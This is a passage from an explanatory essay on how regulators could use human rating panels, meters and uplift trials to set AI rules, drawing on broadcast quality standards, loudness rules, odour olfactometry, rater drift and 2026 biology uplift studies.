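BT.500 offers a gentler alternative for difficult conditions, such as online panels or tests run in several laboratories. A computer estimates each rater's bias and consistency along with the quality of each item. It subtracts the bias and gives inconsistent raters less weight, so that someone whose grades scatter twice as widely counts for a quarter as much. But the method measures bias against the rest of the panel, so it can't detect when the whole panel is lenient.

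### Why 4 out of 5 is not a fixed level of quality

In BT.500, the ITU considers it inappropriate to read the results of most methods "in absolute terms", because grades vary with the range of items in the test. This is a strong reason not to write a law requiring any voice that scores 4 or more to be identified as AI, though a legislator would probably like to.

Laboratories in four countries measured this effect by putting the same test pictures into two series, one of mostly slightly damaged pictures and the other of mostly badly damaged ones. The test pictures tended to get lower grades in the first series and higher grades in the second. The effect was strongest for the version of the impairment scale in which judges see the original and the processed clip twice, and it also appeared in the comparison method. Only the continuous quality scale showed no sign of it, probably because the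 surrounding pictures shift both marks in a pair and subtracting one mark from the other cancels the shift.

So a voice might score 4.2 in a session full of robotic voices and 3.7 among excellent ones. Under the legislator's rule, it would have to announce itself after the first test but not the second. Its maker would want the regulator to test it alongside the best voices on the market. As voices improve, the same effect would make scores from different years hard to compare.

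People are also reluctant to give grades at the ends of the scale, especially the top, so even an untouched original may average less than 5. If recordings of real people average 4.6, a rule that applies only above 4.7 would miss a synthetic voice that sounds exactly like a person.

ITU also reports a study that found systematic differences between laboratories. It suggests that some groups of observers may be more skilled than others, even among non-experts, but says this needs more research. A larger panel would not remove these differences. If one laboratory's panels consistently grade 0.3 points lower than another's, the voice that scored 3.6 at the second would score 3.3 at the first, however many people took part. Regulators therefore have to calibrate panels against one another.

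### Setting the limit as a difference

A regulator can avoid much of this by writing the reference into the rule. For example, the rule might require a spoken disclosure if raters place a synthetic voice less than 10 points below recordings of the real speaker on the 0-to-100 scale. Each rater scores both without knowing which is which, and the laboratory analyses the differences between each rater's two scores.

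Suppose the clone averages 4 points below the speaker and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. With 24 raters, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −4 to 12, so the panel has not shown that the gap is under 10. With 60 raters and the same results, the interval runs from about −1 to 9, and the rule applies. The equivalence test for fake videos works the same way, but uses the percentage of correct answers instead of a difference in grades.

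As with the cigarettes, the choice of reference affects how strict the rule is. BT.500 asks for an original of the best possible quality and says a flawless one is crucial for stable results.

### Replacing the panel with a meter

If raters are responding to something that an instrument can measure, the regulator can use a panel once and regulate the measurement afterwards, as the EU did with flickering lamps. Under BT.500, a panel grades clips with increasing amounts of a distortion D, and the laboratory fits a curve to the mean grades:

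p = 1 / (1 + e^(G(D − D_M)))

Here p is the mean grade converted to a scale from 0 to 1, D_M is the amount of distortion at which the grade is halfway down the scale, and G sets how steeply the grade falls. On the impairment scale, engineers treat a mean of 4.5, or p = 0.875, as the point where the damage becomes visible. If D_M is 30 and G is 0.2, the curve reaches that point when D is about 20. The law can then set a limit of 20, which inspectors can check with the instrument alone.

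Broadcast loudness is a successful example of measurement based on human judgment. ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023) describes how engineers built the standard meter from listeners' judgments. In the first experiment, 97 people at five sites heard 96 recordings from radio and television, and adjusted each until it seemed as loud as a woman speaking English at a fixed level. Each judgment was therefore a number of decibels relative to a reference instead of a grade, so no one had to decide what a grade of 4 means.

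Seven developers entered ten meters in a contest to predict these results. A simple formula that a researcher had added as a baseline did best, although some of the complicated meters were statistically level with it. Some of the losing developers objected that the recordings were too narrow a sample. The organisers invited them to submit recordings that would be harder for the formula, and two did. Twenty new listeners matched 96 of these, and an extended version of the formula predicted their judgments better than those in the first set. After a third experiment with stereo and surround sound, the correlation between the meter and the listeners across all 336 recordings was 0.977. Asking competitors for hard cases was a good test because they had a strong incentive to find failures.

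The meter filters the sound to imitate the effect of the listener's head and to reduce low frequencies. It then calculates

loudness = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀(ΣGz)

where z is the average power in each channel and G is that channel's weight. Sounds from the rear speakers count for 1.41 times as much as sounds from the front, since people may hear them as louder. The meter works through the programme in overlapping blocks of 0.4 seconds, ignoring any that are nearly silent and then any that are more than 10 decibels below the average of the rest.

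The Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act of 2010 requires American television to follow an industry standard that uses this meter. Under that standard, an advertisement's average loudness must not exceed that of the surrounding programmes, according to *Updates to the Commission's Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2025) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. The limit is relative to a reference, so a station can check it without a panel. If the FCC notifies a station of a pattern of complaints, the station must check 24 hours of its output within 30 days.

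### What the meter misses

Complaints fell in the first years after the rules took effect in December 2012, but later rose from about 750 in 2022 and 825 in 2023 to at least 1,700 in 2024. Complaints are weak evidence of how loud advertisements are, since they also depend on who chooses to complain. The broadcasters' trade association asked the FCC how many of the complaints concerned broadcast stations, according to Communications Daily's *Industry groups say FCC can't tighten CALM Act rules* (2025).

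But a plausible explanation is that the limit applies to average loudness. The FCC had heard reports of advertisers who start with a very loud sound and then turn the volume down to keep the average within the limit. For example, a 30-second advertisement could be 6 decibels louder than the programme for its first five seconds and about 4 decibels quieter for the other 25, and its average would match the programme's. The quiet part counts in full, because the meter ignores only blocks more than 10 decibels below the average. Viewers will still want to turn the sound down in the first five seconds. Communications Daily reported that the Hearing Loss Association of America told the FCC such openings can be "jarring and unpleasant" even when they comply. The FCC has asked whether the standard should use something other than a simple average.

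ITU describes the meter's reading as an estimate that is less certain for some listeners, recordings and rooms than for others. The meter is also generally unsuitable for pure tones, such as a long bleep, and it leaves out the separate channel that carries deep effects, such as the rumble of an explosion.

The American rules also don't cover streaming services. Compton (2026) reported in *California cracks down on loud streaming ads under new state law* that from 1 July 2026 California would ban streaming advertisements louder than the programmes they interrupt.

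A meter for how natural a voice sounds would be a program that predicts a panel's grades. Predicting these grades would be harder than measuring loudness, which is one fairly stable aspect of hearing, and the program, like any benchmark, would need regular comparison with human results. The regulator could still use it for routine checks if the rule defined the limit by the panel's result, presumed the program's reading to be correct, and let anyone who disputed the reading ask for a panel. The CALM Act has no such provision. It made the technical standard itself the legal test, so an advertisement that startles viewers is lawful as long as its average loudness is low enough.

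## Choosing the panel and keeping it stable

A regulator that relies on a panel, even if only to settle disputes about a meter, has to decide who sits on it and make sure that a score from next year's panel means the same as one from today's. Laboratories that measure industrial smells offer unusually good evidence on both problems, because they follow a common European standard and regularly measure the same samples to see whether they agree.

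### Who should be on the panel

Experts are the better choice when a question has an answer that ordinary people are unlikely to know, such as whether a contract would hold up in court or which of two neighbouring factories a smell comes from. In England, a single officer decides where the smell comes from and, according to the Environment Agency's *Your permit condition for odour management*, must personally smell it outside the site before recording a breach of the permit. The officer must also consider whether the smell could offend people nearby, including unusually sensitive ones, even if the officer doesn't mind it.

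A single expert is quick and can give reasons, but another expert may reach a different verdict. Van Harreveld, in *Odor Regulation and the History of Odor Measurement in Europe*, reported that decisions in the UK varied widely when they depended on the judgement of environmental health officers. Van Harreveld, who worked for an odour-measurement company, expected numerical limits to improve matters. The Environment Agency's guidance contained such limits for some years, but a new version has dropped them, according to *Goodbye odour limits in UK*.

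Members of the public are the natural raters for a rule about deceiving the public, because an expert's opinion can't change whether a clip deceived them. Experts can still show the limit of what anyone can detect. If people who use language models every day can't tell an AI-written text from human writing, ordinary readers almost certainly can't. But experienced users can recognise AI-written articles that ordinary readers can't, so ordinary readers' failure to detect a text doesn't show that experienced users would fail too.

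Employees of the company under test are a poor choice even if they are honest. The Environment Agency's *Assessing the impact of odour* warns factories that their staff lose sensitivity to the site's smells and may not realise it, because they can smell everything else as well as before. Staff may also be fond of their workplace, and people who can't stand a smell tend to work elsewhere. Engineers who look at one generator's clips all day may similarly get used to its flaws, or they may become unusually alert to them, and either would make them unlike the public.

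Training makes raters more consistent and gives them a shared vocabulary, which is why the EU trains the tasters who grade olive oil. But training also changes what the panel measures, as the short training videos did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. If a rule is about unprepared viewers, the laboratory should teach raters how to use the buttons and the scale, but not how to spot a fake.

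A laboratory can control the screen, the sound and the distractions, while an online panel is larger, cheaper and closer to everyday viewing. The Environment Agency tried out portable equipment for measuring smells outdoors, but the users got no useful results because the smell kept changing, their sensitivity varied, and they got distracted. Online raters have some of the same weaknesses, although a video file stays the same. For a rule about what people see on their phones, a regulator could take its verdict from a large online panel and have a small laboratory panel judge some of the same clips to find out how much the viewing conditions matter.

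The last choice is between a panel that represents the population and one screened for a particular level of ability. Odour laboratories screen their panellists because, according to Van Harreveld, people's sense of smell varies too much for a panel of fewer than ten to represent the population, and a larger panel isn't practical. This reason hardly applies to judging short videos, because a regulator can cheaply recruit hundreds of raters online. It applies much more to judging long conversations with a chatbot, or reports that take a specialist an hour to read.

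Regulators can also combine the two. Van Harreveld describes studies in which a small screened panel measures the smell leaving a factory, and a computer model predicts how much of it reaches each neighbourhood. Researchers then phone 100 to 250 residents, without revealing that the survey is about smells, and count how many are annoyed. Repeating this at five or more levels of exposure gives a curve linking the panel's measurement to public annoyance. For fakes, a small panel could measure each new generator, and an occasional survey of unsuspecting viewers could show how many people a generator with a given score deceives.

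### How a panel measures a smell

The European standard EN 13725 defines the strength of a smell by how much a laboratory has to dilute it before people stop noticing it. The current edition, the European Committee for Standardization's *Stationary source emissions* (2022), describes the method as objective and the panel as "being the sensor".

In *A Comparative Study of Japanese and European Olfactometry Standards*, Ueno, Higuchi and colleagues followed a 1999 draft of the standard. Each assessor sniffed at two ports, only one of which carried the smell, chose the one they thought carried it, and said whether they were certain, had an inkling or were guessing. The laboratory started with the smell too dilute to detect and kept doubling its concentration until the assessor had been both right and certain twice in a row. The assessor's threshold is the geometric mean of the last dilution they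 missed and the first they detected. For someone who misses a smell at 2,000-fold dilution and detects it at 1,000-fold, that is √(2,000 × 1,000), or about 1,400-fold.

The panel's result is the dilution at the 50% detection point. By definition, air at that point contains one European odour unit per cubic metre, so a sample that had to be diluted 1,000 times contained 1,000 units per cubic metre. *Is this the end of n-butanol for olfactometry* explains how the standard ties the unit to a physical quantity. One unit of any smell is as detectable to the panel as 123 micrograms of n-butanol, a sweetish-smelling alcohol, in a cubic metre of air, or 40 parts per billion.

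The unit only works if the panel detects n-butanol at about 40 parts per billion. An odour laboratory can't calibrate people's noses the way an engineer calibrates a gas analyser, so it chooses people whose thresholds are already close to that value. Members must have an average threshold between 20 and 80 parts per billion, which is half to double the reference value. The laboratory must collect at least ten estimates for each candidate from at least three separate days, and it rejects candidates whose estimates vary too much. Scentroid's *Panellist Screening* also lists rules of conduct. Members may not eat or smoke for half an hour before a session, must stay away if they have a cold, and must spend 15 minutes in the odour room before they start.

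Many people fail screening, though how many depends on the test. Of the 20 people Ueno and colleagues tested, 18 passed the Japanese test, which is meant to exclude only people with a poor sense of smell, but only six or seven passed the European one (the paper gives both counts). *Key Odorants from Pig Production* reports testing 18 people, 24 to 30 times each, to get a panel of eight.

Those who pass may not be typical either. The average threshold in Ueno and colleagues' group was about 81 parts per billion, so the upper limit of 80 excluded nearly half the people the group was meant to represent, while the lower limit excluded about 5%. If thresholds in the population follow the same distribution, only about a fifth of people would detect n-butanol at 40 parts per billion, the level that half of a qualified panel detects. This is a rough estimate from a small group in Tokyo, but it shows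 that a qualified panel can be much more sensitive than the average person.

The standard also allows assessors to answer yes or no instead of choosing a port (forced choice). Van Harreveld (2021), in *Update on the revised EN 13725:2021*, reported that comparisons between laboratories supported treating the two methods as equivalent. But only "certain" answers count in forced choice, which removes much of its usual protection against rater bias, because a hesitant assessor will appear less sensitive to odour than a confident one.

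Odour units don't measure unpleasantness. Dutch limits from 1984 applied equally to a bread factory and a rendering plant, which processes animal carcasses, and the Netherlands adopted a more flexible approach in 1995. A panel that measures how often people mistake a fake for the real thing has the same limitation, since a convincing video of a cat would get the same score as an equally convincing video of a finance director.

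### What a limit of 1,000 units is worth

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1147* (2018) gives a range of 200 to 1,000 odour units per cubic metre for the air released by plants that treat waste biologically, such as composting plants. *First odour emission limit value in the whole Europe* adds that laboratories check the level every six months under EN 13725, unless the plant monitors ammonia instead.

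How much a plant manager can trust the result depends on reproducibility, which is how closely different laboratories agree on the same sample. *Odor measurements according to EN 13725* (2014) analysed 412 measurements of 33 odour sources from ten rounds of testing in which several laboratories measured the same material. For smells other than n-butanol, the standard deviation on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 0.108 for repeated results from one laboratory and 0.282 for results from different laboratories.

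Two single results with standard deviation s will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × s in 95% of cases. Within one laboratory this limit is 0.30 on the log10 scale, so the higher result is at most about double the lower. Between laboratories it is about 0.8, a factor of 6.3, so one laboratory could report 400 units for a sample and another 2,500 without either having made a mistake.

Now suppose that a plant's air contains exactly 1,000 units, in the sense that this is the average that a great many laboratories would report. The ranges below would contain 95% of results:

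| Test | Range of results |
|---|---|
| One measurement by one laboratory | 280–3,570 |
| Average of four measurements by one laboratory | 300–3,320 |
| Average of one measurement from each of four laboratories | 530–1,890 |

Repeating the test at the same laboratory barely helps, because the repeats share whatever is peculiar to that laboratory and its panel. Going to four laboratories costs a similar number of measurements and narrows the range much more. (The averages are geometric, and the calculation treats all variation beyond the 0.108 as belonging to the laboratory. A laboratory that changed its panel between tests might do somewhat better.)

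With a single test, a plant that releases 2,000 units has a 14% chance of a result below the limit of 1,000, and a plant that releases 500 has the same chance of a result above it. An inspector would need a result above about 2,900 to be 95% confident that a plant exceeds the limit, and a result below about 340 to be equally confident that it complies. Although the limit looks precise, any result between those two figures is inconclusive.

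### Why calibration on one smell did not carry over

The 2014 analysis contradicted EN 13725's assumption that a panel with the right sensitivity to n-butanol, the reference smell, would also have the right sensitivity to other smells, such as those from pigsties and paint shops. The variation due to the laboratory, the panel and the session differed significantly between n-butanol and other smells, so a laboratory that had done well with n-butanol would not necessarily do well with others.

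Antonsson, Cordes and colleagues (2024), in *Odor emission measurements*, analyzed the responses of 368 individual assessors, rather than whole panels, in 21 rounds of testing between 2016 and 2022. Sensitivity to n-butanol didn't transfer to other substances or mixtures. According to *Is this the end of n-butanol for olfactometry*, this may be because only a few of the receptors in the nose respond to n-butanol. A person with a fault in one of them may fail the n-butanol test and still be good at smelling a mixture that stimulates many receptors.

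Antonsson and colleagues also used these responses to simulate panels of different sizes. Larger panels reduced the disagreement between laboratories only modestly, which the researchers attributed to laboratories not choosing their members at random. If a laboratory favours people who are especially sensitive to sulphur, for example, five more people chosen in the same way will share the bias.

The people on the panel may matter more than the equipment. Ueno and colleagues formed one panel of six people who had passed the European screening and another of six who had failed it. Both panels measured six industrial smells by the Japanese and European methods. When the same panel used both methods, the results usually agreed closely. Results differed more between the two panels, by a factor of five for the smell of excrement under the European method. However, the panels worked on different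 days, so the samples may have changed in between.

The 2022 revision of the standard keeps n-butanol but lets laboratories add other reference smells, including mixtures, once they have established how each compares with n-butanol. According to Van Harreveld's update, laboratories can now also estimate their uncertainty from duplicate samples of real environmental smells, and the estimate accounts for changes in who is on the panel.

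In *Experimental secondary reference odour mass (SROM) measurement for selected four odorants* (2025), Polvara, Scolieri and colleagues tried the new procedure in one laboratory with dimethyl sulphide, toluene, methanethiol and acetaldehyde. They generally found only a slight correlation between people's responses to these substances and to n-butanol. For acetaldehyde the correlation was slightly negative, so people who were more sensitive to n-butanol tended, if anything, to be slightly less sensitive to acetaldehyde.

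A regulator would repeat the mistake if it qualified raters on a standard set of fakes from one generator and assumed they were calibrated for all the others. Someone may pass a test on older generated faces by noticing mismatched earrings, but be unable to judge a face whose only flaw is that it looks too polished. Ivory and colleagues found that skill with faces didn't predict skill with voices, which supports the same concern.

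The regulator can check for this before it relies on a qualification test by having candidates judge clips from several generators and calculating how well their scores on one predict their scores on the others. If the correlation is 0.2, the qualification score accounts for only 4% of the variation between raters on another generator, and the test is mostly a waste of time. Using references from several generators is safer, but the next generator may still have flaws that none of them share. The regulator should therefore sometimes send the same new system to several independently recruited panels, since their disagreement is the best evidence of how uncertain the system's score is.

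### Why raters change

Rater drift is a change over time in how raters judge the same thing. It has several causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

Judges tire within hours. Smell panels can assess only a limited number of samples a day (Chromatography Online, 2025), and the readers of news articles mentioned earlier tired too. Short sessions and a random order deal with most of this problem, since without a random order tired judges rate whichever system comes last.

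Adaptation is a loss of sensitivity through exposure, as happened with the factory staff. Sensitivity can also change with no obvious cause. When Ueno and colleagues screened their two panels, members of one detected n-butanol at around 40 parts per billion, while most members of the other needed 100 to 200. Six months later the panels did not differ significantly. A qualification test from last year may therefore be a poor guide to a rater's sensitivity today.

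Raters can also become more or less willing to call a clip fake without any change in their ability to tell fakes from authentic clips. Suppose that a panel calls 70% of fakes and 30% of authentic clips fake in January, and 80% and 42% in June. Its sensitivity (d′) has stayed at about 1.05, and only its criterion has moved, from 0 to −0.32. A laboratory that recorded only the answers to fakes would wrongly conclude that the panel had improved or that the generators had got worse.

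Assessors learning the reference is harder to notice, because it makes the panel look more reliable. Most Italian odour laboratories repeatedly tested their assessors with n-butanol at the same concentration, 60 parts per million before dilution. *Improvement of olfactometric measurement accuracy and repeatability by optimization of panel selection* describes a "smartening" of the assessors, who learned to guess the answers that would keep them on the panel, whatever they smelled. When the researchers made the test less repetitive, fewer people passed, and the laboratory's measurements of n-butanol became more accurate and consistent. Raters of fakes could just as easily memorise a fixed set of check clips, particularly if they lose paid work when they fail.

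For an AI regulator, the most awkward cause of drift in a panel's judgments is a change in the mix of samples. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people expand a category when examples of it become rare. In the first study, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they would have called purple at the start.

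The shift occurred even when Levari and colleagues told some participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asked others to be consistent, and paid some of those for consistency. It went the other way when blue dots became more common. A similar shift occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposals for scientific studies were unethical.

Later results are more mixed, and much depends on whether people are told if each answer was right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large number of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. Without feedback, their judgments shifted slightly in the direction that Levari and colleagues had found, but the shift was not statistically significant. With feedback, the effect reversed, and volunteers became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. *You shall not pass* found a similar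 reluctance in people checking faces for fake IDs, who missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes two opposite effects of rarity, and feedback helps determine which one occurs.

Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published experiments, tested a version in which women judged whether bodies were overweight while thin bodies became more common. The 2024 test, with 201 participants, found a shift in the expected direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. The group doesn't count this as strong evidence against the effect, because participants saw very few of the ambiguous bodies on which their opinions were likely to change. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* nominates the original study for a further replication and asks for collaborators.

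The original effect is therefore well supported in Levari and colleagues' experiments and less certain elsewhere, but a regulator has good reason to guard against it. As generators improve, obvious fakes will become rare in a panel's work. Raters might then start to call slightly odd authentic clips fake if they get no feedback, or let subtle fakes through if they do. Hiring experts is unlikely to help, since expertise made no apparent difference in the skin-lesion study, although the measure of expertise was crude.

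The laboratory can largely avoid the problem by keeping the share of fakes at half and including the same proportion of obvious ones in every session, whatever companies submit. Forced choice fixes the share of fakes automatically, because every pair contains one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments in which a short block with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets, even in later blocks where targets were rare. A standard warm-up like this before yes/no tests could give every panel similar expectations, provided it doesn't also teach raters how to spot the fakes they are about to judge.

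### Detecting drift with anchors

To detect drift, a laboratory has to show raters something that hasn't changed. Suppose a panel grades synthetic voices from 1 to 5, and every weekly session includes 20 recordings of known quality as hidden anchors. Over the first 20 weeks, the panel's average grade for the anchors is 3.40, and the weekly averages have a standard deviation of 0.08. The laboratory sets warning limits two standard deviations from the average, at 3.24 and 3.56, and action limits three standard deviations away, at 3.16 and 3.64. If a session falls outside the action limits, the laboratory throws out its results and looks for the cause.

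If nothing has changed and the weekly averages follow a normal distribution, this will happen by chance only about once in 370 sessions. But wide limits are slow to catch a small drift. If the panel becomes more lenient by 0.08, its weekly average will exceed 3.64 only about once in 44 sessions. The laboratory can therefore add a second rule to investigate whenever eight weekly averages in a row fall on the same side of 3.40. This rule would catch the same drift after about 19 sessions on average, but any eight consecutive sessions have a 1 in 128 chance of setting off a false alarm.

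The anchors have to stay secret, or raters will learn them the way the Italian assessors learned n-butanol. A laboratory could keep several hundred and draw a different 20 each week, balanced for quality. The anchors should also cover several kinds of flaw, because a panel's ratings of odd breathing can drift while its ratings of robotic rhythm stay steady.

Another approach is to give raters the reference at every judgment. In a method from ASTM (2018), the panel compares a smell with a series of n-butanol samples, each twice as concentrated as the last, and reports which one is equally strong. A rater who has become harsher in general will probably judge both the smell and the samples more harshly, so the match will stay about the same. For voices, the laboratory could provide a series of recordings ranging from robotic to human. The weakness is that raters must ignore differences in kind,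 and it is fairly hard to say whether a voice with perfect rhythm and a metallic tone is as natural as a warm voice that stresses the wrong words.

Panels also change because people leave. The old and new panels should grade the same samples before the old one retires. Suppose they both grade 60 voices, the new panel's grades average 0.30 lower, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.17 to 0.43. If a rule applies above 3.5, a voice that gets 3.4 from the new panel would probably have got about 3.7 from the old one, so the change of panel alone would exempt it. The regulator can add 0.30 to the new panel's grades or lower the limit by the same amount. It shouldn't assume that the gap is the same for every kind of voice, given what happened with n-butanol.

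### Correcting for severe and lenient raters

If different raters judge different samples, a system may do badly just because it got the harsh ones. Researchers who study examinations have the same problem with markers, and often use the many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of the work from the severity of the marker. For synthetic voices it would look like this:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

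- Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives the voice grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below.
- B is how natural the system's voice is.
- D is how difficult the sentence is to say naturally.
- C is how severe the rater is.
- Fₖ is how hard it is for any voice to get grade k instead of the one below.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and the other terms are in the same units, called logits. Suppose B is 1.0, D is 0.2 and F₄ is 0.5. For a lenient rater with a C of −0.5, the right side is 0.8, so the odds of a 4 against a 3 are about 2.2 to 1. When this rater gives one of those two grades, it is a 4 in 69% of cases. For a severe rater with a C of 0.5, the right side is −0.2 and the percentage falls to 45%. A computer finds the values of B, D, C and F that best fit all the grades. The regulator can then compare systems by B, which the model has adjusted for who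 judged them.

A statistical model can correct for differences in raters' severity only if their samples overlap. If one rater grades only company A's voice and another grades only company B's, a difference in scores could come from the voices or from the raters. The model is also valid only if each rater is equally severe with every system. Some raters may be harsh only with Scottish accents, for example, and the laboratory has to look for them by checking whose grades the model predicts badly.

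To measure drift, the laboratory treats the same person in January and in June as two raters and fixes B for the anchor recordings. If the person's C rises from 0.1 to 0.6, they have become half a logit more severe. Without the anchors, the model can only compare raters with one another, so if they all became more severe by the same amount, the voices would appear to have got worse. BT.500's method of correcting for rater bias has the same limitation.

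### AI judges as a steadier substitute

An AI model doesn't get tired, and a stored copy with fixed settings should give much the same answers in five years as it does today. This is attractive for a regulator whose panel drifts. The technology is also less of an obstacle than it was, since Claude Fable 5 told real portraits from fakes better than young adults did in the study by Kim and colleagues.

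But the same study showed how much the choice of model matters. Claude Opus 4.8 called most of the real photographs fake, with a d′ of about 1.3 and a criterion of −1.1. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made that mistake, with a d′ of about 3.2 or more and a criterion of about +0.5 or higher. Few human panels would differ this much in how readily they suspect a fake. If an AI judge's developer withdraws it, replacing it could disrupt the measurements more than years of ordinary drift. A regulator would need a model that it can store and run itself, and it would have to overlap the old and new judges as it would two human panels.

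An AI judge that spots fakes better than people do is also unsuitable for a rule about what people perceive. From the results for single portraits, signal detection theory predicts that Fable 5 would pick the fake from a pair 99% of the time and the young adults 95%. That gap is small, but it could be much larger with a better generator. Like the detection software in the earlier example, an AI judge might respond to traces that no viewer notices, and a system whose fakes fooled everyone would then escape a rule meant to cover it. The regulator could instead train the judge to predict human answers, including mistakes, but would have to keep checking it against people because the stored model wouldn't reflect changes in viewers' habits.

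Running a model many times does not produce a panel. If a model's answers to the same clip have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect for 100 runs is 1 + 99 × 0.9, or about 90, so the 100 answers provide about as much information as one independent answer. Asking the model to play a hundred people of different ages might make the answers more varied, but only a comparison with real people of those ages could show whether the variation is realistic.

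Odour regulators treat instruments cautiously for similar reasons. The Environment Agency says that instruments can't measure odour pollution directly and that calling them "electronic noses" is misleading. They measure chemicals, and it is often too difficult to establish a stable relationship between those chemicals and the smell. A Chromatography Online article on a newer instrument still describes human panels as the gold standard and suggests using the instrument for screening.

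An AI judge could do the same job, much as the automated reviewer does in Pasfield's proposal. For a perceptual threshold, the AI judge could screen out systems far from the limit and send the rest to a human panel, along with a random sample of the screened-out systems to check its decisions. A stored judge can also provide another check for drift. If the panel's grades for new voices rise by 0.3 in six months while the judge's stay level, either the voices have improved in a way the judge can't detect or the panel has become more lenient. The laboratory can tell which by checking the panel's grades for the anchors.

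## Measuring whether a system is useful to people

A consistent, well-chosen panel can still be wrong about usefulness, because people are poor judges of how much a system has helped them. A regulator has two better options. One is an uplift trial, which gives the system to some people but not others and compares what each group gets done. The other is to have the system do the whole job and ask a panel whether the result is good enough.

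### How an uplift trial works

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners repair boilers. It can recruit 200 beginners and assign them at random to two groups, called arms. One arm gets the chatbot, a search engine and the manual. The control arm gets only the search engine and the manual. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the chatbot. Simply comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't would be less reliable, because the users may be younger, richer or handier.

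If 30 of the 100 people with the chatbot fix the boiler, and 20 of the 100 without it, there are three ways to state the uplift:

- The difference is 10 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is 30% / 20%, or 1.5.
- The odds ratio is (30/70) / (20/80), or about 1.7.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, so even this trial has not shown that the chatbot helps.

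A legislator who writes "doubles a novice's chance of success" has chosen the risk ratio, perhaps without realizing it. A ratio can make a small change look dramatic. Going from 1 success per 1,000 people to 3 triples the chance but adds only two successes, while going from 400 to 600 adds 200 successes but multiplies the chance by only 1.5. The right measure for a rule depends on the harm. If a single success could be a catastrophe, the regulator also needs to know how many people are likely to try.

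### Two biology studies

Two studies from 2026 measured whether AI helps novices with biology that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory that randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that represent the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

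The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, and five of the 76 without.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of questions and problems that people can solve on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through many of the questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with a scientific or technical background and some programming experience typically did one longer task each, either with AI or without it.

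| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 and 47 |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Outcome | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy on eight task sets |
| Result with AI | 5.2% | About 17% |
| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |

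Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 but describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The two measures are fairly close here because accuracy was low. If the control group had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would mean an increase to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. A law that set its limit at "four times" without specifying the measure would invite a dispute.

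The laboratory trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. They calculated that, with so few successes in either arm, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling.

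Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. They also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at higher rates. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability under the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the most informative number in the study, but it deserves less trust than a planned result of the same size because the researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the data.

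### Why the two studies disagree

The models don't explain the difference, since both studies used systems from around the middle of 2025. (For the same reason, neither result says how much the models of late 2026 help.)

The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different kinds of work. In the computer-based study, novices were judged on their answers, so they could succeed by copying a correct one from the model. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and the models working alone often beat the novices who used them. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

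Even for tasks done on a computer, how much AI helped depended partly on what made the task hard. AI made no clear difference on one of the eight task sets, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect AI would have helped most with finding it.

The studies also differ in how strongly they support their conclusions. Each of the ten people in the computer-based study answered many questions, so the estimate is precise for those ten but less precise for novices in general. They alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of at random. But each person was compared with themselves, so differences in ability mostly cancel out.

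A regulator therefore has to name the task when describing a model's uplift. The computer-based study is more relevant to a rule about access to knowledge, while the laboratory trial is more relevant to a rule about whether a novice could produce something dangerous, though even that trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### When experts got slower

Uplift can also be negative. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. A panel that only asked them whether the system was useful would have wrongly concluded that it sped them up.

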